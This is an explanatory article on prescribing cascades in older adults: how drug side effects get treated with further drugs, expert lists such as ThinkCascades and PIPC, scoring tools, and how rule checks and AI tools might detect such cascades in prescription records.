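# Prescribing cascades in AI-assisted medicine and why rule checks miss them

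## Side effects, prescriptions and the software that checks them

Medicines can cause symptoms, and doctors sometimes treat those symptoms with more medicine. For example, a doctor prescribes amlodipine to a woman in her seventies with high blood pressure. Amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, a common type of blood-pressure drug. Her blood pressure falls, but some weeks later her ankles swell. She goes back, perhaps to a different doctor, who prescribes a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water. Each prescription has a reason, but the amlodipine caused the swelling, and she now takes two drugs when a smaller dose of the first might have been enough.

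According to the usual explanation of the swelling, set out in the review *Advances in research on the correlation between LTCCBs and cardiovascular diseases*, the drug widens the small arteries, pressure rises in the capillaries beyond them, and fluid leaks into the surrounding tissue. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced...* (Vouri, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) puts the incidence at about 12% for amlodipine and its close relatives, with a risk that grows with dose and time. In older patients it may reach 30%, according to *Reducing prescribing cascades* (Tejani and Perry, 2025). Lowering the dose or stopping the drug usually reduces or clears the swelling. Adding a strong diuretic brings new risks, including dehydration, kidney injury, incontinence and falls. When a reaction to one drug leads to the prescription of another, doctors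 call the sequence a prescribing cascade.

### Adverse drug reactions

"Side effect" is the everyday term for an adverse drug reaction, which is an unintended, harmful effect of a medicine. The World Health Organization's 1972 definition covers only reactions at normal doses, while the European Union extended the term in 2010 to include reactions from medication errors and from uses outside a drug's approved purposes, as *Role of Pharmacogenetics in Adverse Drug Reactions* recounts. The swollen ankles meet even the narrow definition, since the patient took an ordinary dose as directed.

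Pharmacologists sort adverse drug reactions into types. Type A reactions exaggerate the drug's normal effect, as when a blood-pressure tablet lowers the pressure too far or a blood thinner causes bleeding. They are dose-dependent and predictable, whereas Type B reactions, such as a severe allergy to penicillin, are neither. Lauretani, Testa and colleagues (2026) report in *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* that Type A predominates in older people and accounts for most preventable reactions. They attribute about 5% of all hospital admissions to adverse drug reactions. Doherty, Perry and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterising prescribing cascades in older community-dwelling adults attending general practice* that estimates for older adults alone run as high as 23%.

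As people age, their kidneys clear drugs more slowly. The liver loses between 20 and 40% of its mass and an even larger share of its blood flow, so drugs that rely on it to break them down can build up. Body fat rises to around 25% in men and 40% in women over 70, compared with 15 to 20% in young adults, so fat-soluble drugs such as the benzodiazepines (a family of sedatives) stay in the body longer. The brain also becomes more sensitive to sedatives and opioids, and the reflexes that keep blood pressure steady on standing up grow weaker, so an ordinary dose can act like a large one. Frailty, the general loss of physical reserve, adds to the risk. Lauretani and colleagues cite evidence that hospital patients who scored above a fairly low threshold on a frailty index were twice as likely as others to have at least one adverse reaction during their stay.

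Older people also take more drugs, because they have more illnesses. Polypharmacy is the regular use of several medicines, commonly five or more. That threshold is a convention, and Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki (2026) point out in *Appropriateness over Numbers* that researchers have used well over a hundred definitions. In 2017–2018, 44% of Americans aged 65 or over met the five-drug threshold. Many of them need every drug they take. A person with diabetes, heart disease and lung disease can reach five without any doubtful prescriptions, so the number alone is weak evidence of bad prescribing. But taking more drugs does raise the odds of a reaction, and makes it harder to tell which drug caused it.

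When a drug does more harm than good, the remedy is deprescribing, which means reducing or stopping the drug in a planned, supervised way. Supervision matters because some drugs, such as benzodiazepines and beta-blockers, cause withdrawal effects when a patient stops abruptly. Pstrągowski and colleagues judge deprescribing feasible and generally safe, and say its benefits depend on how doctors do it. It also goes against the profession's habits. Clinical guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time and recommend treatments to start, and few include criteria for stopping them.

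### Why a reaction looks like a new illness

A swollen ankle alone doesn't show whether the cause is a calcium channel blocker or heart failure. Doherty and colleagues use this confusion as their example of how a diuretic comes to be prescribed after a calcium channel blocker. Constipation, dizziness and fatigue are common drug reactions in older people, but each has many other possible causes. A patient with four chronic conditions will usually have at least one that could explain the new symptom. In frail patients, the reaction may not resemble a textbook side effect and can appear as a fall, sudden confusion, or a gradual loss of the ability to manage at home.

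Delay makes the link between a drug and its side effect easier to miss. Ankle swelling becomes more common over roughly the first six months on a calcium channel blocker. By then the patient no longer thinks of the prescription as new, and the doctor she sees may not know about it.

Tejani and Perry discuss a case in which several such puzzles overlap. A 70-year-old woman takes 14 prescription drugs and four supplements, and her diagnoses include "unexplained laryngitis". Two of her inhaled medicines and one of her antidepressants can cause hoarseness. She also takes pantoprazole, an acid reducer, for suspected reflux, which doctors sometimes blame for hoarseness. Another of her antidepressants, venlafaxine, can upset the stomach and disturb sleep, and she takes three further drugs for anxiety, low mood or sleep. Tejani and Perry present these only as possible cascades. A medication list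 doesn't show which drug came first or why the prescriber chose it.

A rural doctor who reviewed their article blamed a habit of "reflexively treating new symptoms with medications". That seems fair, but doctors can also make the opposite error. Some patients on amlodipine do develop heart failure, and a doctor who blames the drug for their symptoms will diagnose it late.

### The path of a prescription

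A prescription starts in a consultation, where the prescriber hears the complaint, examines the patient, decides on a diagnosis and chooses a drug, dose and quantity. In most practices, the prescriber now does this using an electronic health record, which holds the patient's diagnoses, test results, notes and current medicines. The prescribing software checks the order, the prescriber signs it, and the software sends it to a pharmacy. A pharmacist reviews the order, supplies the drug and tells the patient how to take it. When a long-term medicine needs renewing, the patient or the pharmacy asks the prescriber, who often approves the renewal without a new consultation.

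Physicians and pharmacists see different parts of a patient's history. In the Canadian interviews reported in *Physician and Pharmacist Medication Decision-Making in the Time of Electronic Health Records*, physicians had records of diagnoses and tests, while pharmacists had detailed records of the drugs they had supplied. Most of the community pharmacists could not see why a doctor had prescribed a drug and worked from the prescription and what the patient remembered.

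Finnish pharmacists must review every prescription for its dose, its indication (the reason for prescribing it), harmful interactions, duplicates and possible overuse. Yet the health record gives them direct access only to prescription and reimbursement data, according to Laakso, Kallio and colleagues (2026) in *Identifying patient data that should be available in community pharmacies*. To learn the diagnosis, they have to ask the patient or contact the care team. Of the 19 clinical pharmacists who answered a survey question about the available data, 15 called the data insufficient, and the panel rated diagnoses, kidney function and blood pressure as the most important additions. In *Extended Pharmacist Assessment of Medication Safety for Nursing Home Residents*, a study in one German region, pharmacists identified 37.7% of all medication problems only after taking the residents' diagnoses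 into account.

England has been opening general practitioners' records to pharmacies in stages. Community Pharmacy England's *GP Connect* (2024, updated May 2025) describes arrangements that let pharmacists see a patient's medicines, test results and measurements such as weight and blood pressure directly in the pharmacy's own software. Access to consultation notes through that software was still under discussion. A pharmacist might therefore see that amlodipine was prescribed before the diuretic but not what the doctor wrote about the patient's ankles. Pharmacists also can't always add to the record, because one in four GPs had not switched on the function that lets a pharmacy enter its consultations as of February 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *One in four pharmacy consultations cannot be added to patient records*.

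General practitioners often have the fullest view of a patient's medicines. In the Dutch practices that Doherty and colleagues studied, the practice's database receives electronic records of drugs from other prescribers once a pharmacy has dispensed them. Even so, *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of medication safety recommendations* (Oude Lansink, Vervloet and colleagues, 2026) reports that limited exchange of information was one of the main complaints in focus groups with Dutch doctors, pharmacists, nurses and patient representatives. Hospital doctors can have even less information. Those in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* describe evenings when the GP surgery is shut, the patient is confused and nobody can supply a medication history. Some drugs from specialist clinics, such as HIV medicines, do not appear in the shared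 record.

Patients also take products they buy for themselves. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a cohort of more than 15,000 older people in Australia and the United States, two thirds of whom had used a supplement or complementary medicine in the previous month. Products bought without a prescription don't appear in dispensing records, so the only way to find out about them is to ask the patient.

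### Rule checks

A rule check is software that compares a prescription with stored facts and raises an alert when a condition someone wrote in advance is met. The same input always gives the same result.

Five kinds of check are common. A dose check compares the amount ordered with a permitted range, sometimes adjusted for age or kidney function. An allergy check looks for the drug, or a chemically related one, among the patient's recorded allergies. An interaction check looks for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, such as an anticoagulant and an antiplatelet drug, which both promote bleeding. A duplication check looks for two drugs that do the same job, such as ibuprofen and naproxen. A contraindication check compares the drug with the patient's conditions, and would raise an alert if a doctor ordered either of those painkillers for someone with failing kidneys.

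All of these are single-order checks, meaning they can run on the new order and the record as it stands that day. A history rule also uses the sequence and timing of past prescriptions. For the woman with swollen ankles, it might raise an alert if a diuretic begins within a year after a calcium channel blocker in a patient with no earlier diuretic and no diagnosis of heart failure. To apply this rule, the software needs prescription dates and a record that goes back far enough to show that the diuretic is new.

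### Three roles for AI

The newer tools include language models, which are AI systems trained on text. They can read records and write recommendations without anyone having to specify each condition in advance. They can do different jobs in prescribing, and the differences matter for safety.

In the first role, the system advises a clinician. A doctor describes the swollen ankles and asks for possible causes, and the model returns a list that may or may not include amlodipine. The model works from whatever the doctor types in or the record software passes along. The doctor examines the patient and decides what to do.

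In its second role, the system reviews the medication list of one patient, or of every patient in a practice, and flags possible problems for a pharmacist or physician to follow up. It can do this without a new symptom or a question from a doctor. Pstrągowski and colleagues expect automated detection to spread to whole populations, but they consider automated tools still unreliable at judging whether a general warning applies to a particular patient.

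In the third role, the system renews or writes the prescription itself, as in current programmes in the US state of Utah. A person may review each order before it reaches the pharmacy or afterwards, or may review only a sample. The same underlying model could fill all three roles, so its name is little help in judging the risk. It is more useful to know what information the system receives and who can stop a mistake. For example, a system that renews amlodipine will have information about swollen ankles only if its questions cover them, the patient volunteers them, or they are already in the record.

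### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

Two figures describe how well any such monitor performs, whether it is a rule or a language model. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that prove to be true. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 patients, 40 of whom really have a prescribing cascade (the numbers are invented):

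| | Cascade | No cascade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 30 out of 40, or 75%, which matters most to the ten patients the monitor missed. Positive predictive value is 30 out of 60, or 50%, which matters most to the pharmacist who has to work through all 60 alerts.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose the same monitor, with the same sensitivity and rate of false alarms among patients without a cascade, screens 1,000 patients of whom only four have one. It will flag three of the four and about 31 of the others, so its positive predictive value drops to roughly 9%.

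To calculate either figure, someone must establish which cases are true. The usual method is chart review, in which clinicians read the patient's full record and judge what happened and why. In the Dutch study by Doherty and colleagues, a search of prescription records for known drug pairs found 21 possible cascades in 18 patients. A general practitioner and a pharmacist read the records and confirmed six, a positive predictive value of 28.6%. They could not decide on three of the others, which counted as not confirmed. The search's sensitivity is unknown because the reviewers did not also read the records of the 692 patients it had not flagged.

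## What counts as a prescribing cascade

Experts have widened the definition of a prescribing cascade since the mid-1990s. It originally covered cases where a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes another drug to treat it. It now also includes cases where the doctor knows the first drug caused the symptom and still prescribes another to treat it.

### From a mistaken diagnosis to a treated side effect

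Two geriatricians, Paula Rochon and Jerry Gurwitz, coined the term "prescribing cascade" in 1995, as Tejani and Perry recount. *Optimising drug treatment for elderly people* (Rochon and Gurwitz, 1997) describes the sequence. A patient has an adverse reaction to a drug, and a doctor mistakes the reaction for a new medical condition and prescribes another drug to treat it. The patient then risks further reactions from a treatment she may not need. Researchers call the first drug the index drug, or drug A, and the second the marker drug, or drug B.

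Rochon and Gurwitz gave three examples, all from studies of people aged 65 or over in New Jersey's Medicaid programme, which is public insurance for people on low incomes. The first involved non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen that can raise blood pressure. Recent users' odds of starting a blood-pressure drug were 1.66 times those of non-users. Another study followed 9,249 patients who had begun treatment for high blood pressure. Those taking only thiazide diuretics, which raise uric acid, had about twice the risk of starting a gout drug, while those on other blood-pressure drugs had no extra risk.

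The last example was metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug that can cause stiffness and tremor. Patients who took it had three times the odds of starting levodopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. The odds ratio rose from 1.19 at doses up to 10 mg a day to 5.25 above 20 mg, though the estimate for the highest doses is imprecise. If the drug is the cause, we would expect the risk to rise with the dose. None of these comparisons shows why the doctors prescribed the second drug.

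The doctors' mistakes, if they made any, also differ from case to case. A diagnosis of Parkinson's disease is wrong if metoclopramide caused the patient's tremor, but a patient who develops gout on a thiazide does have gout. The doctor who treats the gout may have missed only its cause, or may have known the cause all along. Rochon and Gurwitz seem to have allowed for this. In their conclusion, they describe the cascade more loosely, as extra drug treatment begun after an adverse reaction, and they advise doctors to treat a reaction with a new drug only as "the choice of last resort", which a doctor can do only after recognising the reaction.

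McCarthy, Visentin and Rochon (2019), in *Assessing the Scope and Appropriateness of Prescribing Cascades*, made the wider definition explicit, including recognised reactions because these can also lead to bad prescribing. A doctor who knows that amlodipine caused a patient's swollen ankles can still add a diuretic when lowering the amlodipine dose would have been enough. They also argued that some cascades help the patient. Dreischulte, Shahid and colleagues (2022), in *Prescribing Cascades*, defined a cascade simply as the treatment of an adverse drug reaction with another drug, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

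The older wording is still in use. In July 2026, Onder, Gurwitz and colleagues opened an editorial with the definition based on misinterpretation, which they described as the traditional one. Rochon co-wrote that editorial and the 1997 and 2019 papers, so the two definitions hardly belong to rival schools. The choice of definition affects which cases researchers count. Under the narrow definition, they have to exclude every case in which the doctor knew the cause, which requires evidence of what the doctor knew.

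### Intention and appropriateness

Once the definition includes recognised reactions, two distinctions become necessary. A cascade is intentional if the prescriber knows that the marker drug treats a side effect, and unintentional otherwise. It is appropriate if the benefits of the combination outweigh its risks for the patient and no better option is available. Bryła, Woroń and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error*, run these together at one point, writing of cascades as "appropriate or inappropriate (intended/unintended)". But all four combinations are possible, as these invented cases show:

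| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A doctor knows that morphine has made a patient constipated and prescribes a laxative, because the patient needs the morphine. | A doctor knows that amlodipine has made a patient's ankles swell and adds a diuretic without considering a lower dose. |
| Unintentional | A doctor blames the constipation on old age and prescribes the same laxative. | A doctor takes the swelling for heart failure and adds a diuretic. |

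A doctor who blames old age for constipation caused by morphine still chooses the right drug by prescribing a laxative. The mistake does no harm at first, but when the patient stops taking morphine, nobody may think to stop the laxative.

Experts who rate cascades seem to give more weight to whether the reaction could be managed another way than to whether a doctor would misread it. Rochon, O’Mahony and colleagues (2025), in *International expert panel’s potentially inappropriate prescribing cascades (PIPC) list*, asked 12 specialists from eight countries to rate 107 published cascades. The final list contains 65 that at least three quarters of the panel considered potentially inappropriate. When panel members rated a cascade this way, they also chose the factor that had influenced them most. In 54% of cases it was that the reaction could be managed another way, such as by reducing the dose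 or switching drugs. In 31% it was the likelihood that a doctor would misread the reaction.

The word "potentially" matters because the panel was judging pairs of drugs, not patients. According to Bryła and colleagues, McCarthy, Visentin and Rochon would also ask whether the cascade serves the individual patient's goals and whether someone has explained its risks, benefits and long-term effects to her. The answer can change as her condition changes. For example, a diuretic that made sense while she needed a high dose of amlodipine may have no purpose once the dose is lowered.

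### Cascades that patients need

Dreischulte and colleagues go further and argue that some cascades are necessary. In a passage that Drug Topics' *Prescribing Cascades Can Often Lead to Polypharmacy for Older Adults* (2025) quotes, they write that leaving the second drug out of a necessary cascade is undertreatment, so doctors should actively recommend it. Leaving it out of a cascade that is only appropriate isn't necessarily undertreatment. The difference depends on how far the benefits exceed the risks.

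Opioids and laxatives are the standard example. Opioids slow the gut and cause constipation, but a patient in severe pain may have no good substitute. Australian Pharmacist's *Choosing Wisely* describes some cascades as very beneficial or even lifesaving, but advises prescribers to keep reviewing every drug involved. That advice is sensible because the patient needs the laxative only for as long as they need the opioid.

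If some cascades are necessary, a monitor that treats every marker drug as an error could cause harm by discouraging doctors from prescribing drugs their patients need. It would also miss patients who never receive a second drug they need. For example, a search for suspicious drug pairs will not find a constipated patient on morphine who never receives a laxative, because her record has no second prescription.

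### Interactions, duplicates and prevention

Harmful drug interactions are one of several prescribing problems that resemble cascades. An interaction depends only on the patient taking both drugs, in any order and for any reason, whereas in a cascade the index drug comes first and the doctor prescribes the marker drug because of the patient's reaction to it.

A cascade can also produce a drug interaction. Cholinesterase inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for dementia, increase the activity of the chemical messenger acetylcholine and can cause incontinence. Some patients then receive a bladder drug that blocks acetylcholine. Pstrągowski and colleagues point out that the two drugs counteract each other.

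Unlike duplicates, the drugs in a cascade often have different uses, such as an NSAID for pain and a tablet to lower the blood pressure that the NSAID raised. Two drugs are enough to form a cascade, so it doesn't require polypharmacy, and a patient can take ten drugs without having one.

Drugs prescribed in advance to prevent side effects are harder to separate from cascades. Doctors often prescribe an acid reducer with an NSAID to protect the stomach, or folic acid with methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system. MDLinx's *Medication maze* calls this a "prophylactic" cascade, and Australian Pharmacist also counts both pairs as cascades. But if a cascade must start with an adverse reaction, these prescriptions don't qualify, because the doctor acts before any reaction occurs. This narrower definition seems better because it separates routine good care from the treatment of harm.

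The same two drugs can be either a prescribing cascade or prevention. The PIPC list includes a stomach-protecting drug prescribed after an NSAID has caused gastritis, an ulcer or bleeding. To tell this apart from prevention, a reviewer needs to know whether the stomach trouble began before the stomach-protecting drug was prescribed.

It is reasonable to ask whether doctors need the concept of a prescribing cascade when there are so many similar ones. In *Prescribing cascades*, Rochon, O'Mahony and colleagues (2025) reply to Wehling, who had asked this about the PIPC list. By their account, Wehling stressed longer sequences of drugs and the importance of choosing a good first drug. They answer that a simple pair is frequently the first step in a longer cascade, though they cite no study for this. Their stronger argument is that existing lists of risky medicines judge drugs individually and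 do not explicitly flag cascades. A calcium channel blocker and a diuretic can each be a reasonable choice on its own, so a reviewer has to look at how one led to the other.

### Hard cases

Whether a laxative for a patient taking an opioid counts as a prescribing cascade depends on when the doctor prescribes it. If she prescribes both drugs on the same day, the laxative is preventive. If she waits until the patient is constipated, the laxative is part of an intentional cascade, and probably a necessary one. The PIPC list includes laxatives after calcium channel blockers, tricyclic antidepressants and iron supplements, but not after opioids.

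The 1997 and 2019 definitions differ when a doctor recognises a reaction to a drug the patient needs. Suppose amlodipine is the only drug that controls a patient's blood pressure. Her doctor recognises that it is causing her ankle swelling, lowers the dose as far as he safely can, and adds a diuretic. This is not a cascade under a strict reading of the 1997 definition, because he has not mistaken the swelling for a new condition. The 2019 definition counts it as an intentional cascade, which may well be appropriate. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite real cases from chart reviews, in which prescribers had recorded the swelling as drug-induced and added a diuretic anyway, sometimes immediately after reducing the dose.

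A withdrawal effect can also start a cascade. Some patients become agitated when they come off a benzodiazepine, and a doctor may then prescribe an antipsychotic. Doherty and colleagues call this a discontinuation cascade. It broadly fits the idea of a cascade because the benzodiazepine is still responsible for the agitation. But their standard search rule required the patient to be taking the index drug (here, the benzodiazepine) when the marker drug (the antipsychotic) was started, so they had to write a separate rule for withdrawal.

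Rochon and Gurwitz later extended the concept to reactions that patients treat with over-the-counter remedies. In their example, which Pstrągowski and colleagues repeat, a patient takes bismuth subsalicylate because her cholinesterase inhibitor upsets her stomach. No doctor has prescribed the second drug, but the cause and the added risk are the same as in any other cascade.

The index drug can also be an over-the-counter product. Bryła and colleagues describe how NSAIDs bought without a prescription can raise blood pressure and lead a doctor to start treatment for it. They give a similar example with older antihistamines, which can impair thinking and lead to a prescription for a dementia drug. In these cases the prescription record contains only the second drug.

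A pacemaker stretches the definition furthest. Cholinesterase inhibitors can slow the heartbeat, and a doctor who does not suspect the drug may refer the patient for a pacemaker. Rochon and Gurwitz count this as an extension of the prescribing cascade. A strict definition based on two drugs would exclude it, even though a change of medicine might have made the pacemaker unnecessary. This case gives designers of monitors a reason to track procedures as well as prescriptions.

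### The nine ThinkCascades

There are a great many possible cascades, so researchers have tried to agree on which matter most. In *ThinkCascades*, McCarthy, Savage and colleagues (2022) started with 139 candidates, both intentional and unintentional, from published papers and their own clinical experience. They then used a Delphi process, in which experts answer a series of surveys and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Forty clinicians from six countries completed the first round, and 31 completed the third. The clinicians included geriatricians, primary care doctors, pharmacists and nurses.

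The panel rated each cascade's clinical importance on a five-point scale. McCarthy and colleagues defined a clinically important cascade as one in which the risks of the two drugs together probably exceed the benefits. A cascade went forward if at least 70% of the panel gave it one of the top two ratings, and 32 of the 139 met that threshold in the first round.

In the second round, the panel ranked the surviving cascades. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the panel's agreement was only 0.17, far below the 0.70 that McCarthy and colleagues had set as consensus. Cascades near the bottom of the survey page also tended to be ranked lower, which suggests that their position influenced the answers. McCarthy and colleagues therefore went back to ratings for the third round and varied the order of the cascades, and thirteen passed.

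The research team merged two similar cascades and removed three more, leaving nine. The original protocol had not included this last step. The team wanted the tool to show potentially inappropriate prescribing, which they thought typically happens when a clinician mistakes a side effect for a new condition. This idea helped shape the final list, although the first inventory had included cascades in which the clinician recognised the side effect.

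The table gives the nine pairs and the reaction that links each one. The last column summarises the alternatives that Bryła and colleagues recommend.

| Index drug | Reaction | Marker drug | Alternative to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium channel blocker | Swelling, usually of the ankles | Diuretic | Lower the dose or switch to another type of blood-pressure drug |
| Diuretic | Urinary urgency or incontinence | Drug for an overactive bladder | Reassess the type, dose and need |
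| Antipsychotic | Stiffness, tremor and other movement problems | Drug for Parkinson's disease | Lower the dose or switch antipsychotic |
| Benzodiazepine | Impaired memory or thinking | Dementia drug | Withdraw the benzodiazepine gradually |
| Benzodiazepine | Agitation, either while taking it or on withdrawal | Antipsychotic | For withdrawal, taper more slowly and use non-drug measures |
| Antidepressant of the SSRI or SNRI type | Insomnia | Sleeping drug | Change the time of the dose or switch antidepressant |
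| NSAID | High blood pressure | Blood-pressure drug | Reassess the need or use another painkiller |
| Bladder drug that blocks acetylcholine | Impaired memory or thinking | Dementia drug | Withdraw the bladder drug and reassess the need |
| Alpha-1 blocker, often for an enlarged prostate | Dizziness or a fall in blood pressure on standing | Drug for vertigo | Change the dose or the blood-pressure treatment |

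ThinkCascades records expert judgement about which prescribing cascades are important. Even its best-known entry, the calcium channel blocker cascade, received one of the top two ratings from only 25 of the 31 panel members in the final round. Panel members said they gave particular weight to how severe the reaction was and whether a doctor could manage it without another drug.

The PIPC project drew on the same 139 candidates, but its longer list omits three of the nine cascades: an antipsychotic for agitation linked to a benzodiazepine, a sleeping drug after an SSRI or SNRI, and a dementia drug after a bladder drug. A monitor built from either list alone would miss cascades that the other panel considered important.

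### Scoring a suspected cascade

A reviewer can use a list to see which drug pairs to suspect, but she still has to assess the patient. In 2017 Ponte and colleagues proposed a scoring tool for this assessment. According to slides from the International Deprescribing Journal Club (2024), they modelled it on the Naranjo scale, a questionnaire for judging how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. The tool has four items and a maximum score of eight, and a score of four or more indicates a cascade.

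The next table applies the version of the definition that Bryła and colleagues reproduce to two invented patients who take amlodipine and have swollen ankles. Both receive a diuretic and improve. One doctor mistakes the swelling for heart failure and leaves the amlodipine unchanged, while the other recognises it as a side effect and lowers the amlodipine dose.

| Item | Points | Reaction misread | Reaction recognised |
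|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an adverse reaction? | Doubtful 0; yes 1; yes, but misunderstood 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What did the doctor do about the index drug? | Stopped it 0; reduced the dose 1; continued it unchanged or used another drug of the same group 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Did the patient receive a second drug for the reaction? | No 0; yes 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What was the result? | Improved 0; worse or unchanged 1; new reaction 2; new reaction needing a third drug 3 | 0 | 0 |
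| Total | Maximum 8 | 5 | 3 |

The misread reaction scores five and counts as a cascade. If the diuretic then made that patient dizzy and a doctor prescribed something for the dizziness, her score would rise to eight. The recognised reaction scores three and does not count, even though it meets the 2019 definition.

The scoring also gives four points for a misread reaction with the index drug unchanged, so on a literal reading a patient could reach the threshold without receiving a second drug. The last item depends on how the patient responds, which nobody knows on the day of the prescription, so the tool is more useful for reviewing a possible cascade afterwards than for preventing one. Bryła and colleagues describe the tool as an aid to clinical reasoning and say it lacks established validation.

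Dreischulte and colleagues deal with appropriateness separately. In the version Bryła and colleagues give, which also lacks formal validation, the reviewer asks six questions:

1. Has the index drug caused a clinically relevant adverse reaction, or does it pose a risk of one?
2. Does the patient still need the index drug?
3. Could an adjustment to the treatment, such as a lower dose, prevent the reaction?
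4. Could a switch to another drug prevent it?
5. Can the marker drug help with the reaction?
6. Do the benefits of the whole combination outweigh its risks?

The third question is probably decisive for the patient whose doctor suspected heart failure. Nobody has tried a lower dose of amlodipine, so there is little reason yet for a diuretic. The other patient's doctor has lowered the dose, so the reviewer would next consider whether a different blood-pressure drug might work. None of the six questions is about whether the prescriber knew of the reaction, so a reviewer could reject an intentional cascade or accept an unintentional one.

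### What a detector has to judge

A pharmacist or software program looking for prescribing cascades has to judge both cause and appropriateness. Judging cause means establishing that the patient had a reaction after starting the index drug, that the index drug caused it, and that the prescriber chose the marker drug to treat it. Prescription dates show only the order of the drugs. For instance, amlodipine and many diuretics both lower blood pressure, so a doctor may add a diuretic simply because the patient's pressure is still too high.

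A reviewer therefore needs to know what happened between the two prescriptions. The International Deprescribing Journal Club slides recommend a timeline of medication changes, side effects and related events. Doherty and colleagues used the diagnoses that Dutch general practitioners had attached to each prescription. If both drugs belonged to the same diagnosis or episode of care, the reviewers concluded that the second was not treating a side effect of the first. The rule is sensible for blood pressure, but it depends on the doctor having recorded the right diagnosis, and a doctor who mistakes swelling for heart failure will record heart failure.

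Judging appropriateness requires knowing whether the patient still needs the index drug, what alternatives she has tried, and what matters to her. Pstrągowski and colleagues argue that software cannot compute appropriateness. Their claim is true of any list of drug pairs, but it may prove too strong for systems that can read a doctor's notes.

Rochon and colleagues told members of the PIPC panel to assume that the doctor had a good reason for prescribing the index drug, that this drug had caused or contributed to the reaction, and that the doctor had prescribed the marker drug to treat it. When a patient's record matches a pair on the list, someone still has to check whether those assumptions are true of that patient.

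## How a series of reasonable prescriptions does harm

Several doctors can each prescribe sensibly for the same patient and together leave her worse off. The argument for this claim has three premises:

1. Each prescriber makes a reasonable choice, given the causes and treatments he considers.
2. Each prescriber leaves out the same kind of cause, namely a drug the patient already takes.
3. Each new drug adds a new risk.

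If all three are true, the series can harm the patient even though no single prescription looks wrong.

Forgetting an existing drug does harm only if that drug is a likely cause of the new symptom. If the patient has heart failure, a diuretic is the right treatment whether or not her doctor thought about amlodipine. Calling the prescriptions in a cascade "reasonable" means only that they fit the doctor's diagnosis. Swelling is one of amlodipine's best-known side effects, so a doctor who forgets it has still made a mistake, however well he weighs the causes he remembers.

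### One patient, three cascades

Three of the nine ThinkCascades pairs form a chain, because the marker drug of one pair is the index drug of the next. The following hypothetical patient goes through all three.

A 78-year-old woman has high blood pressure. Her doctor prescribes amlodipine, 5 mg a day at first and then 10 mg. Few colleagues would object. *Calcium Channel Blockers* (Moran, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 44 of 50 treatment protocols in an international blood-pressure programme include a drug of this type in the first step, and that 13 recommend the maximum dose as the second step. The drugs are cheap, and patients don't need blood tests while taking them.

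About ten weeks later her ankles swell. The delay is typical. In *A Retrospective, Observational, EMR-Based Real-World Evidence Study*, swelling in patients on amlodipine appeared after 69 days on average. She sees a different doctor, who suspects heart failure, which is common at her age and dangerous to miss. He orders a heart scan and meanwhile prescribes furosemide, a strong diuretic. He doesn't consider going back to 5 mg of amlodipine or trying another blood-pressure drug. Furosemide can cause dehydration, low potassium and a fall in blood pressure when she stands up, and according to research cited in *Amlodipine and frusemide*, diuretics may not relieve this kind of swelling effectively.

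The scan is normal, but nobody stops the furosemide. She now has to hurry to the toilet and doesn't always get there in time. A third prescriber diagnoses an overactive bladder, a common condition in older people, and prescribes oxybutynin, which relaxes the bladder by blocking acetylcholine. He could have asked whether she still needed the furosemide. Oxybutynin adds a risk of constipation and confusion.

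Some months later her daughter notices that she has become forgetful and sometimes confused. A doctor at a memory clinic tests her and, because her score is low, diagnoses early Alzheimer's disease. He prescribes donepezil, a cholinesterase inhibitor. He could instead have stopped the oxybutynin and repeated the test. Donepezil can cause fainting and, as Tejani and Perry note, incontinence, which might lead someone to raise her dose of oxybutynin. *An examination of three prescribing cascades in a cohort of older adults* covers 5,772 people with dementia in Nova Scotia who took a cholinesterase inhibitor, and reports 60 cases in which a bladder drug like oxybutynin followed.

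The patient began with one drug and now takes four. Each new diagnosis made the next prescription easier to justify. When the memory clinic doctor reads her medication list, he sees furosemide for swelling and oxybutynin for an overactive bladder, each with an apparent purpose. To find the original problem, he would have to question every earlier decision back to the dose of amlodipine.

This full chain is an illustration. The ThinkCascades panel rated the three pairs separately, and evidence about each pair doesn't show how many patients go through all three. If, hypothetically, one in ten patients on each drug went on to the next, only one amlodipine user in a thousand would end up on donepezil for this reason.

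### The evidence on bladder drugs

The step from furosemide to oxybutynin has weaker support than its place in ThinkCascades suggests. Growdon, Jing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Loop diuretics and subsequent use of urinary symptom medications in older adults* that the pair was listed because of expert opinion rather than published evidence. They tested the link using the records of US veterans aged 66 or over who had started a loop diuretic (the family that includes furosemide) and a drug for urinary symptoms within six months of each other.

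If diuretics lead doctors to prescribe urinary drugs, more patients should start the urinary drug after the diuretic than before it, so a ratio of after to before above 1 would point to a cascade. Growdon and colleagues found that 17,735 veterans started the urinary drug after the diuretic and 25,190 started it before, a ratio of 0.70. Correcting for changes over the years in how often doctors prescribed each drug gave an adjusted sequence ratio of 0.74.

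The reversal came from patients who already had a urinary diagnosis. When Growdon and colleagues left them out, the ratio was 1.01, which is no sign of a cascade in either direction. They speculate that doctors expect diuretics to cause urinary symptoms and therefore don't treat those symptoms with another drug, perhaps even when a man with an enlarged prostate would benefit from one. They also speculate that some urinary drugs worsen heart failure, which doctors then treat with diuretics.

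A cascade did appear in some groups. Among men without an earlier urinary diagnosis, the ratio was 1.52 for those with heart failure and 0.83 for those without it. It was also above 1 for men with many other illnesses and for those who had recently been in hospital. Growdon and colleagues compared groups on about 20 characteristics, so some of the differences could be due to chance. But the heart failure result has a plausible explanation. These men need their diuretic, so a doctor can't simply stop it when they have trouble reaching the toilet.

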